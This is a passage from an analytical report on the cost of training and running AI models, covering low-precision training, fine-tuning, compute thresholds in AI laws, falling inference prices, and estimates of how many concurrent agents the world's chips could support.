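The figure is plausible. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token: two to compute the output, as in inference, and four to work out how to correct the weights. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Each chip would have had to run at about 23% of its peak 8-bit speed, which is within the 15–35% that Denain and Wu (2026) assume for this kind of work in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. At the rents they assume, $1.50 to $3 an hour per chip, training V3 would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

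The $5.6 million is small compared with the cost of running agents. At the $13 an hour per agent calculated earlier for Claude Fable 5.2, it would run 49 agents for a year.

But the total covers only the chip time for the official run. It leaves out salaries and, as DeepSeek points out, all the earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. V3 learned some of its reasoning from one of DeepSeek's R1 models, whose training isn't in the table either.

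Denain and Wu estimated how much such omissions matter. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research computing when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared it with the estimated cost of the final runs behind the models each company released, and added an earlier estimate for OpenAI:

| Company | Spending on research computing | Share for final runs |
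|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, V3 would account for $25 million to $58 million of research computing instead of $5.6 million. These shares are rough. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model that may have cost $5 million to $51 million to train, and it falls to about 12% without that model.

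Some of the experiments test a method on smaller models before the main training run. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek tested 8-bit training on models with 16 billion and 230 billion weights before using it for V3, because testing every choice at full size would have cost too much.

A company that follows the frontier should be able to skip many experiments and spend more of its budget on final runs. MiniMax's share fits that prediction but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Epoch AI also notes that followers with little computing power have a reason to try risky ideas for saving it, since they lose less from a failed run than a frontier laboratory does. They still need computing power to find out whether an idea works at a larger scale.

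### Training in 8 and 4 bits

DeepSeek reduced the cost of training V3 partly by training in 8 bits. Training requires three large matrix multiplications for each layer. One computes the layer's output, and the other two calculate how the error depends on the layer's input and on its weights. DeepSeek performed all three in 8-bit floating point, which in theory doubles the speed compared with 16-bit training.

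It kept other parts at 16 or 32 bits because they are sensitive to rounding, or because they take so little time that fewer bits would hardly help. These include attention, the output layer and the component that chooses the experts for each token. It also kept the master copy of the weights at 32 bits, for the same reason as in quantization-aware training.

Adding up the results also introduced errors, because a layer's output is the sum of thousands of products and the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision while it adds them. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the running total to 32-bit storage after every 128 products. In trial runs of about a trillion tokens, the 8-bit models' loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit models'.

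*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) treats this custom engineering as evidence that earlier 8-bit methods were not stable enough to save money. The same doubt then arose about 4-bit methods, which round far more coarsely.

Repeated rounding in one direction is particularly harmful. Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* gives the example of storing 3.2 in a format whose nearest values are 3 and 4. Ordinary rounding always gives 3, so the error of 0.2 can build up over many steps. Stochastic rounding gives 3 80% of the time and 4 20% of the time, which averages 3.2. Individual results are less accurate on average, but their errors tend to cancel.

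In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, using stochastic rounding for the corrections. It also spread outliers over neighbouring values and used the same rounded weights to compute the output and to trace errors back. It kept about 16% of the main layers at 16 bits, most of them at the end of the network. When Nvidia put every main layer in 4 bits, training broke down because the last few layers need a wider range of values than 4 bits can provide.

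Compared with a model trained in 8 bits, the 4-bit model had a loss less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly over 1.5% higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model was slightly better at mathematics (86.9 against 86.2) and worse at programming (56.7 against 59.5). Nvidia suspects the programming gap is noise, but if it is real, it could matter for coding agents.

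Nvidia then scaled up the method. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training a model with 120 billion weights in 4 bits on 25 trillion tokens, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes doing the same for a model with 550 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens. Nvidia believed the Ultra run was the largest successful 4-bit training run at the time.

To measure the effect of 4-bit training on Ultra, Nvidia took copies of the model at three points in the run and trained each for another 74 billion tokens in 16 bits. On average, the 4-bit model's loss was less than 0.4% higher than the copies' loss. This is weaker evidence than a full comparison, because the copies had already been trained on trillions of tokens in 4 bits and nobody trained a second Ultra entirely in 16 bits. The test also helped diagnose an instability that arose at one point in Ultra's training. Switching to 16 bits didn't cure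 it, so rounding was probably not the cause.

Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, compared several 4-bit methods on models with 8 and 30 billion weights, using up to a trillion tokens. Their best combination of methods brought the larger model's loss to within 0.81% of 16-bit training. Even with that combination, the 8-billion-weight model broke down after 300 billion tokens when all its layers were in 4 bits. The ranking of the methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better at first. A developer who wants to save money with 4-bit training therefore has to pay for long tests.

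The saving is also smaller than the chips' specifications suggest. On a GB300, 4-bit arithmetic is three times as fast as 8-bit, but when Nvidia trained Llama models on GB200 and GB300 chips, it measured speedups of 1.31 to 1.73 times, which cut chip time by 24% to 42%. The speedups were smaller partly because Nvidia's recipe leaves attention at higher precision. Nvidia claims a larger speedup of 1.9 times in *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference*, but that figure compares 4-bit training on newer chips with 8-bit training on older ones, so it includes the gain from the newer chips.

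### Adapting a model someone else paid for

DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours to train R1 from its V3 base model. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $294,000, or about 5% of what it cost to train V3. An outsider who starts from V3's open weights can avoid the cost of training V3.

Memory used to be the main obstacle to fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples. Ordinary fine-tuning needs 12 bytes of memory per weight: 2 for the 16-bit weight itself, 2 for the gradient used to update it, and 8 for two running averages that the usual training algorithm keeps. A model with 65 billion weights therefore needs 780 GB.

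Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them:

*W′ = W + B × A*

If *W* is a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, it has 67 million entries. *B* could have 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and *A* 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Their product is as large as *W*, but together they contain only 262,000 weights, or 0.4% as many. In 2023, Dettmers and colleagues combined this with quantization in a method called QLoRA, which stores the frozen weights in 4 bits. For the same model, with additions of 0.4% throughout, the memory comes to:

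| | Full fine-tuning | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 130 GB | 32.5 GB |
| Added matrices | none | 0.5 GB |
| Corrections | 130 GB | 0.5 GB |
| Running averages | 520 GB | 2 GB |
| Total | 780 GB | 35.5 GB |

The total leaves out the scaling factors for the 4-bit weights and the activations, but these also fit on a single 48 GB GPU. The method saves much less arithmetic than memory. The GPU still runs every token through the whole model and propagates the errors back through it. It skips only computing the gradients for the frozen weights, which is at most a third of the work.

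LoRA is still a common way to fine-tune, including in commercial services. It suits an owner who wants an agent to learn a company's tools or a particular style of report. Developers who want to change a model more deeply still tend to train all of its weights, which takes more than 4 bits of memory per weight even if the model was released in 4-bit form. DeepSeek kept a 32-bit master copy of the weights while preparing V4 for 4-bit use, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. For the Pro version's 1.6 trillion weights, that copy alone takes 6.4 TB, nearly three times the memory of the eight-chip server in the earlier examples.

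Distillation can also update a whole family of models cheaply. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two models, with 120 and 30 billion weights, that Nvidia distilled for a trillion tokens each, using the next-larger Nemotron 3 model as the teacher. The 120-billion-weight student has 12 billion active weights, so training it took about 7 × 10²² operations. Running its teacher, Ultra, which has 55 billion active weights, over the text took about 1.1 × 10²³ more. The total is a tenth of what it took to pretrain Nemotron 3 Super, or roughly $300,000 at DeepSeek's cost per operation, not counting the later stages or the cost of building the teacher.

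### How fast the bill is falling

Several groups have estimated how fast the computation needed for a given level of ability is falling. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that it fell by a factor of about 3 a year for language models. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated a factor of about 6 a year, with a range from 1 to 50. The same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimated a factor of 16 to 60 a year for developers catching up with an earlier frontier.

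The choice of rate makes an extraordinary difference. If a model costs $100 million to train today, matching it in two years would cost:

| Yearly improvement | Cost after two years |
|---|---|
| 3 times | $11 million |
| 6 times | $2.8 million |
| 16 times | $390,000 |
| 60 times | $28,000 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, using models released up to 2023, before training for long reasoning became common. Benchmark scores can rise faster than text prediction improves, because developers can train for the skills that benchmarks test. The catch-up figure also includes savings from distillation, because a follower can train on a stronger model's answers and the calculation leaves out the stronger model's cost.

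A high rate may be realistic for a while for an actor who has access to such a teacher, but not for a laboratory that has to discover a new ability by itself. The last row of the table is hard to believe even for a follower, since $28,000 buys only 0.5% of the chip time that V3 took. Low-precision training lowers the cost beyond all these rates, because it makes each operation cheaper without reducing the number of operations.

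Meanwhile, leading AI companies are spending more on computing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Much of this money pays for serving customers rather than training, but training runs have grown too. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI historically used about 100 times as much computation for each new generation of GPT, except for GPT-5.

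Even a developer of open models can spend on this scale. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s Nemotron 3.5 Just Launched* cites a report by The Information that Nvidia has capped its cloud budget for developing Nemotron at $7 billion through fiscal 2028. At DeepSeek's cost per operation, the main training run for Nemotron 3 Ultra would have cost about $11 million. The budget covers several years and larger models, but the gap still shows that the cost of one run is a poor guide to the cost of a research programme.

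### Laws that count training operations

Several laws base extra oversight of a model on the number of operations used to train it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶. At DeepSeek's cost per operation, reaching those thresholds would take about $16 million and $160 million of chip time. The thresholds are the same at every precision, so a developer who trains in 4 bits reaches them at a lower cost.

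Some capable models stay below both. Multiplying active weights by tokens and by six gives these approximate counts for pretraining:

| Model | Active weights | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 12 billion | 25 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ |

Nvidia reports that Ultra performs about as well as Kimi K2.6 and other large open models on agent and reasoning tests. Its pretraining compute is only two-thirds of the EU threshold. Whether Ultra crosses the threshold could depend on what other compute counts, because the model also went through reinforcement learning, was distilled from more than ten specialised teacher models and was trained partly on synthetic text.

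The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines include the computation used to generate synthetic training data in a model's training total. A developer who has a teacher model generate millions of solutions for distillation therefore has to count the computation used to generate them. This covers only part of the computation behind the student's skills, because training the teacher takes far more, and the student gains the teacher's skills without repeating that training.

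Under the guidelines' separate test for modifications, someone who changes an existing model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the change takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For V3, a third would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, or $1.8 million at DeepSeek's rate. Judging by GPU-hours, a project like R1 would fall well below that threshold, and a QLoRA fine-tune would fall even further below it.

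California's definition counts the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. A developer who modifies a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations therefore can't get under the threshold by counting only the operations used for the modification. The definition is less likely to cover a new, smaller student model trained on the larger model's text, because the student's own training may take a thousandth as many operations.

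New York's legislature addressed this case in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. The state then agreed to amendments that brought the act closer to California's law, so the amended act may not cover the same models. The 2025 clause would in any case have exempted a distillation on the scale of Nvidia's $300,000 example, even with a frontier model as the teacher.

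The argument for thresholds is mainly practical. A developer can calculate how many operations training will take before it begins, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. A high threshold also exempts small companies and universities while covering the runs most likely to produce abilities new to regulators. In the EU, the threshold of 10²⁵ operations is only a first filter. The Commission can use other grounds to designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses none.

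The objection is that the filter will miss more models with any particular ability as training needs less computation. If the computation needed falls sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two, below the EU threshold. Distillation can shorten that time. Epoch AI concluded at the end of 2025 that when a frontier model gains a new ability, most people will probably be able to use that ability without restrictions within a year. Lowering the thresholds would cover many developers whose models pose little risk, so regulators would need to test what models near the threshold can do.

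A training threshold also doesn't depend on how many copies of a model run. Someone who downloads a student model and runs 10,000 agents on it has done no training.

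## How fast the cost of running an agent is falling

Training is a one-time cost, but an actor pays for every hour an agent runs. How fast that running cost is falling depends on what the comparison holds fixed. In a hypothetical market, last year's best model used a million tokens on a standard job at $10 per million, and its price hasn't changed. A new, smaller model does the job equally well with half as many tokens at $2 per million, so the job costs $1. The new best model uses two million tokens at $20 per million, so the job costs $40.

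| What stays fixed | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular model, per million tokens | $10 | $10 | none |
| Last year's best quality, per million tokens | $10 | $2 | 5 times cheaper |
| Last year's best quality, per job | $10 | $1 | 10 times cheaper |
| The best model on sale, per job | $10 | $40 | 4 times dearer |

Published estimates for the real market disagree at least as much, and largely for the same reason.

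### The price of a token

In March 2025, Epoch AI measured how quickly token prices had fallen at a fixed level of performance. It set milestones, such as GPT-4's score, on six benchmarks and tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached each one. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone.

Some of that range comes from curve fitting and short data series. The price of matching GPT-4's performance on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024, or 27-fold per year. Epoch AI reported 40-fold because it fitted a trend line, which starts above the first price and ends below the last. The 900-fold figure comes from four models released within seven months, and Epoch AI doubted that the fastest falls would continue.

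Another popular figure comes from Stanford's AI Index, cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. The index reports that the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens in about two years. Both prices also appear in Epoch AI's table, so the AI Index and Epoch AI are not independent evidence.

A price index for the whole market gives a much slower fall. At the Oxford Internet Institute, Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models and estimated the capability of 782 models from their benchmark scores. He then fitted the equation

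*log price = constant + β × capability + month effect*

Here *β* is how much more buyers pay for a more capable model, and the month effects measure how prices change at constant capability. Economists call this a hedonic index, and statistical agencies use it for products whose quality keeps changing, such as computers.

Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%). The list prices of unchanged models fell by only 7% a year. The average price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the whole fall in price at constant capability came from new models that offered more capability for about the same money.

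The 40% figure depends on how Zhu measured capability. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs that developers might have trained on the questions. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the distances between them, which the index depends on. His alternative methods give central estimates from 29% to 59% a year.

The fall was also uneven. Half of it came in two months of 2025, and the index didn't fall at all between January and July 2026. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory or a lack of cheap new models could have kept prices up during that period, but Zhu did not test either explanation.

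His series probably stops just before a large price cut. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its smaller models, by 80% (Willison, 2026), to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. According to *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* (Tom's Hardware), GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 and $15 in March and had the same benchmark score as Luna at its highest setting. That is a 12.5-fold fall in about four months. At that pace, prices would fall almost 2,000-fold in a year, so this one comparison is a poor basis for an annual rate.

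Zhu's index is also limited for counting agents because it assumes three input tokens for every output token and leaves out discounts for cached input, which makes up about 95% of the tokens in the developers' logs. The index would not reflect a cut like the one Anthropic made to the price of cached tokens between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2.

How much such a cut saves depends on the seller's prices and on the agent's work. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured coding agents on Kimi K3. Cached input made up 90–94% of their tokens but only 27–38% of the cost. Output made up about 3% of the tokens and half of the cost, so halving its price would make these agents about 25% cheaper to run. In the developers' logs, where output was 11.2% of the cost, the same cut would save less than 6%.

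### The cost of reaching a score

A token price is misleading if newer models need more tokens for the same answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the tokens each model used by their prices. They used the lowest prices on offer between April 2024 and November 2025 and fitted an equation much like Zhu's, but with benchmark cost instead of token price.

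The main estimates cover only models on the price-performance frontier, those for which no earlier model was both cheaper and better. The cost of achieving a given score on graduate-level science and competition mathematics fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The average for software engineering was similar, but that estimate is very uncertain because only 19 models had the necessary data. Including all models nearly halved the estimated rates of decline.

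The cost of achieving high scores fell much faster than the cost of achieving low ones. On the GPQA Diamond benchmark, it fell 31-fold a year for scores in the highest range and 1.7-fold a year for scores in the lowest.

*The plunging price of thought*, a report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, gives the largest recent estimate of the fall in cost, about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, 7.9% of the original cost (0.53⁴) remains after four quarters, a 12.7-fold fall, which Epoch AI rounds to 13.

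They used five benchmarks, two of mathematics, one of science and two of game puzzles, and found the cheapest way to reach each score at each date. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives quarterly rates for different cases, which convert to these annual ones:

| Case | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 39–43% | 7-fold to 9-fold |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16-fold to 19-fold |
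| Average of all five benchmarks | 47% | 13-fold |
| When a model first reaches a score | 66% | 75-fold |
| Two years after that | 32% | 4.7-fold |

The last two rows matter most for a forecast because they imply that a new ability gets cheaper quickly at first and then more slowly. This pattern was clear in only three of the five benchmarks. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to reach a score can charge extra until competitors catch up, but they did not test this explanation.

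The fall was even larger in one of their examples. OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall. Cheaper tokens can't explain all of that, because o3 would have had to cost $870 per million output tokens, 725 times Luna's price of $1.20 and more than ten times the highest price in Epoch AI's 2025 table. Much of the saving must have come from shorter answers, since $0.0004 pays for at most 333 of Luna's output tokens, or about 250 words.

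The 13-fold rate is too optimistic for agents. It assumes that buyers always switch to the cheapest model that can reach the score, and few do. Developers may also train models for these particular tests, which would make a cheap model look better than it is at other work. None of the five benchmarks involves hours of work with tools, so the cost of agent work may not have fallen as fast.

The different rates may be consistent, because Zhu gives every listed model the same weight, however few people use it, while Emberson and Roodman follow only the cheapest one. When Zhu weighted 56 models by their use in 2025, he found that prices fell 21-fold a year, compared with 7-fold without the weights. That sample covers only one marketplace and one year, but it suggests that prices fell fastest for the models people used most.

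Tracking only the cheapest capable model doesn't explain the gap by itself, though. In Zhu's data, the lowest token price among models above the January 2025 median capability fell 1.6-fold a year. Among models in what had been the top quarter, it fell 2.3-fold. Unlike those figures, Emberson and Roodman's include savings from shorter answers.

### The cost of a finished task

The most useful series for an owner of agents would track the cost of a completed piece of work, but the evidence on that cost is weak. Zhu multiplied each model's token price by the number of output tokens it needed for a fixed set of tests. His central estimates range from a fall of 38% a year to a rise of 120%, depending on the time window, and all of them are compatible with no change. He reported a result for completed tasks in the first version of his paper but withdrew that result in November 2026.

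His result doesn't refute Emberson and Roodman's, mainly because he had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. His data also include only 14 of the 87 models in their series of cheapest options.

The cost of finished work depends on the success rate as much as on the price. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, agents given only the original bug report solved one programming problem 47% of the time with low reasoning effort and 99% of the time with more. If failures are easy to detect, the low-effort agent saves money on this problem only if an attempt costs less than 47% as much as a high-effort one. The agents almost always succeeded when the same problem was described in a more organised way, so an owner may be able to cut the cost of finished work even if prices stay the same.

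Tasks are also coming to require more model calls. A chatbot answers a question with one call, while the agents in the developers' logs made 128 an hour. Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the inference cost of a process run by agents will rise more than fivefold by 2028, despite more efficient models. The forecast is compatible with the measured falls, because a company can pay less for each step and still pay more in total if its agents take many more steps.

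### The cost of the best model

The best models have become more expensive to use, even though reaching any given benchmark score has become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on their benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. In an extreme case they cite, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running a version of o3 on the ARC-AGI reasoning test.

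When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast, so some of the progress at the frontier came from spending more. Holding cost constant made much less difference for mathematics and software engineering.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks this burden will last. He argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by enabling models to make good use of longer outputs, so users have to pay for the extra length to get the benefit.

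Ord next compares two ways of spending more computation, using charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning model o1. The model's score on competition mathematics rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much computation for inference, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much for reinforcement learning. Because the gain from reinforcement learning was about half as large, Ord estimates that matching the gain from inference would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as much reinforcement learning.

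A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but it has to pay for inference on every task. An extra $100 million spent on training adds 10 cents to the cost of each task if the model does a billion tasks, and 1 cent if it does ten billion. An extra dollar of inference on each task raises the cost per task by a dollar, however many tasks the model does.

Jean-Stanislas Denain replied in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that although new abilities often need long and expensive outputs at first, the cost of a given ability falls quickly afterwards. In his example, copying the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 with the first AI that can do it. If the cost falls tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

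He also gives measurements from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. To score roughly 27%, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much, but the total cost still fell by a factor of three in eight months, equivalent to a factor of about five a year.

Denain doubts the 10,000-fold estimate too. OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, so Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points. Better training methods can also make reinforcement learning more efficient. Denain cites research in which one method gained more than twice as much from additional computation as another, although at a much smaller scale than o1.

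He acknowledges that his reply has limits. Models below a certain size may never make good general agents, however well developers distil them. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the cost measured on benchmarks may be falling faster than the cost of real work.

Denain is probably right about fixed tasks, but the rising costs Ord describes still affect anyone who wants to do harder tasks as the best models improve. If the best model costs $10 per task this year, $30 next year and $90 the year after, and each one becomes ten times cheaper within a year of its release, a buyer who always stays a year behind pays $1, then $3, then $9. Waiting makes each task much cheaper, but the cost per task still triples every year unless the buyer stays with tasks that an older model can already do.

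### How much quantization and distillation contribute

No study has separately measured how much quantization or distillation contributes to the fall in cost. Clubic credits both methods with the falling prices but gives no figure for either. It is still possible to put some bounds on their contributions.

Gundlach and colleagues come closest to separating the causes. They reasoned that anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Falling profit margins should therefore affect open-weight models much less than closed ones. Their decomposition is

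*total fall = competition × hardware × algorithms*

They estimated the effect of competition by dividing the rate for closed models by the rate for open ones. They then divided the open-model rate by the fall in hardware prices and attributed the remaining factor of about 3 a year to algorithms. Given a total factor of 5 to 10 a year, hardware and competition together would account for a factor of 1.7 to 3.3.

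The factor of 3 includes much besides distillation, such as better training data and mixture-of-experts designs. It should also include quantization and better serving software, since it covers anything other than cheaper hardware that lowers the cost of running an open model. Quantization and distillation together would then account for at most a 3-fold fall in cost per year. On a logarithmic scale, which suits effects that multiply, that upper limit is between half and two-thirds of the total fall.

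Quantization and distillation could contribute somewhat more than this ceiling. If developers of closed models distil more effectively than developers of open ones, the decomposition wrongly attributes the difference to competition. If its hardware prices already account for newer chips' faster low-precision arithmetic, it also attributes some of the benefit of quantization to hardware.

Since 2023, the cost of achieving a given score has fallen about 2,000-fold, on Emberson and Roodman's estimate. The number of bits also limits how much of that fall quantization alone can explain. Reducing weights from 16 bits to 4 makes them four times smaller. Even the twelvefold gain on the hypothetical server, where the 16-bit model barely fit, would explain only about a third of the fall on a logarithmic scale, and a fourfold gain would explain less than a fifth. The true contribution is probably smaller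 still, because some providers already used fewer than 16 bits in 2023.

Quantization can't repeat most of that gain for models that already ship with 4-bit weights, so anyone who forecasts by extending the past price trend is assuming that other improvements will replace it.

Distillation has no comparable limit, because each new teacher model can train a new student. The savings can recur until the students become too small for the work. This would fit the faster fall in cost at higher scores, and Gundlach and colleagues mention distillation, together with mixture-of-experts designs, as a possible reason for it.

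Quantization, better serving software and newer chips can make a model cheaper to run after its release, while distillation can't. In Zhu's data, the prices of unchanged models fell by only 7% a year. Either those improvements were small, or sellers kept most of the savings and buyers benefited only when a new model came out. The second explanation is more plausible, because better serving can save a lot of memory and time.

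Luna's 80% price cut is an exception. According to Willison, OpenAI attributed it to GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model that engineers used to balance the load between servers and remove unnecessary work from the calculation of each token. Neither improvement requires quantization or distillation. OpenAI also had competitors to undercut, and outsiders can't tell how much of the cut came from lower costs and how much from a lower margin.

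### From falling prices to more agents

The budget formula turns a price trend into a forecast of the number of agents. If the budget and the number of tokens per agent-hour stay the same, a 13-fold fall in the price of tokens allows 13 times as many agents of today's capability. With a budget of $1,000 an hour, an actor who can now run 76 agents on Claude Fable 5.2 would get these numbers after a year:

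| If the cost of an agent-hour changes like | Yearly change | Agents after a year |
|---|---|---|
| The list price of an unchanged model | 7% lower | 82 |
| The token price at constant capability | 40% lower | 127 |
| The cost of a score, Gundlach and colleagues | 5 to 10 times lower | 380 to 760 |
| The cost of a score, Emberson and Roodman | 13 times lower | 990 |
| The cost of running the best models | 3 to 18 times higher | 4 to 25 |

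The first four rows are for agents as good as today's. The last row is for next year's best agents, and the 13-fold rate cannot be used to estimate how many of those the same money will buy.

The rows based on benchmark costs need a further correction, because those costs depend on the length of the answers as well as the price per token. A model that needs half as many tokens for a task makes the task cheaper, but an agent that works the whole hour may use as many tokens as before. It would then finish more tasks, but the same budget would pay for no more agents.

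In Denain's FrontierMath case, GPT-5.2's tokens cost nearly three times as much as o4-mini's. If agents used as many tokens an hour with either model, the same budget would run only about a third as many on GPT-5.2, but those agents would together do about three times as much mathematics as the larger number on o4-mini. A forecast of concurrent agents should therefore use the price of tokens, and a forecast of finished work should use the cost of a task. Similarly, in the last row, if next year's best models cost more per task only because they work longer, the budget can run as many of them as before, but each will finish fewer tasks.

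The 13-fold rate is also a poor guide for actors who already own their chips. Lower margins don't make their hardware faster, and cheaper new chips help only those who buy them. For a fixed set of chips, a better guide is the factor of about 3 a year that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms, though it too includes savings from shorter answers.

These rates become less reliable over longer periods. Two years at 13-fold a year would cut costs 169-fold, but costs fall more slowly as an ability gets older. For abilities that models first reached two years ago, the 4.7-fold rate is the more realistic starting point. At that rate, the 76 agents would become about 360 after a year.

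## Counting agents for laboratories and for the world

Falling prices let a budget pay for more agents only if there are enough chips to run them. Chips are the limit for a large laboratory and for the world as a whole, so the published estimates all use some version of the hardware formula (chips × share used for inference × agents per chip). They range from about 100,000 to almost 2 billion agents.

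### Every chip shipped through 2027

Li and Bye started from projected HBM shipments for 2025 through 2027. They calculated how many GB300-equivalent chips manufacturers could make with that memory, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. They counted all of those chips, so the share in the formula is 100%. Epoch AI reports the result as 33 to 171 million concurrent agents on frontier models, or about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

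The conversion to GB300-equivalents is needed because the world uses a mix of chips. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, the B300 and GB300 provided about 47% of the capacity for agents in mid-2026, the B200 and GB200 26%, and Google's TPU v7 about 14%.

Wccftech reports an Nvidia figure of 57.5 agents per GB300 for the same DeepSeek model, which allows a rough check of the estimates. If Epoch AI used a similar number, 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents would need about 33 million chips, and the frontier estimate would imply one to five agents per chip. The DeepSeek total would still be close to 1.9 billion with longer contexts. The *AgentX* tests ran 48 sessions per B300 with about 112,000 tokens each, and at that rate 33 million chips would run 1.6 billion agents, although those tests had no speed target.

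The number of agents per chip is the weakest part of the frontier estimate, because outsiders can't install Claude or GPT on a server and measure it. Epoch AI lists the cost of an agent-hour among its inputs, and outsiders can use the price to estimate the number instead. Suppose a chip rents for $4 an hour and an agent-hour sells for $13. If half of the price covers profit and overheads, the agent uses $6.50 worth of chip time, so each chip runs 0.6 agents. If profit and overheads take 80% of the price, each chip runs 1.5. This kind of estimate depends on profit margins, which companies rarely publish.

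Li and Bye assume that agents run nonstop, so each one works 168 hours a week, as many as 4.2 full-time employees working 40 hours each. The frontier agents would then work as many hours as about 140 to 720 million people, and the DeepSeek agents as many as 8 billion people. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

An agent can work nonstop only if it always has a task ready, day and night, but the agents in the developers' logs spent most of their open sessions waiting for a person. An agent that runs only while its user is in the office works 40 hours a week, so the factor of 4.2 falls to 1.

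Li and Bye also checked what the agents would have to earn. If only 20% of the computing capacity served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The calculation is

*annual revenue = agents × 20% × 8,760 hours × price of an agent-hour*

At the $13 an hour calculated earlier for Claude Fable 5.2, it gives about $750 billion to $3.9 trillion, so Li and Bye probably assumed a more expensive agent-hour. They expect the leading developers' revenues to reach roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if the recent fivefold annual growth continues. At $13 an hour, that would pay for about 8.8 million agents running nonstop, or 5% to 27% of the number the chips could support. Unless prices fall a lot, the chips may be able to run far more agents than customers pay for.

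### OpenAI's tokens and a person's thoughts

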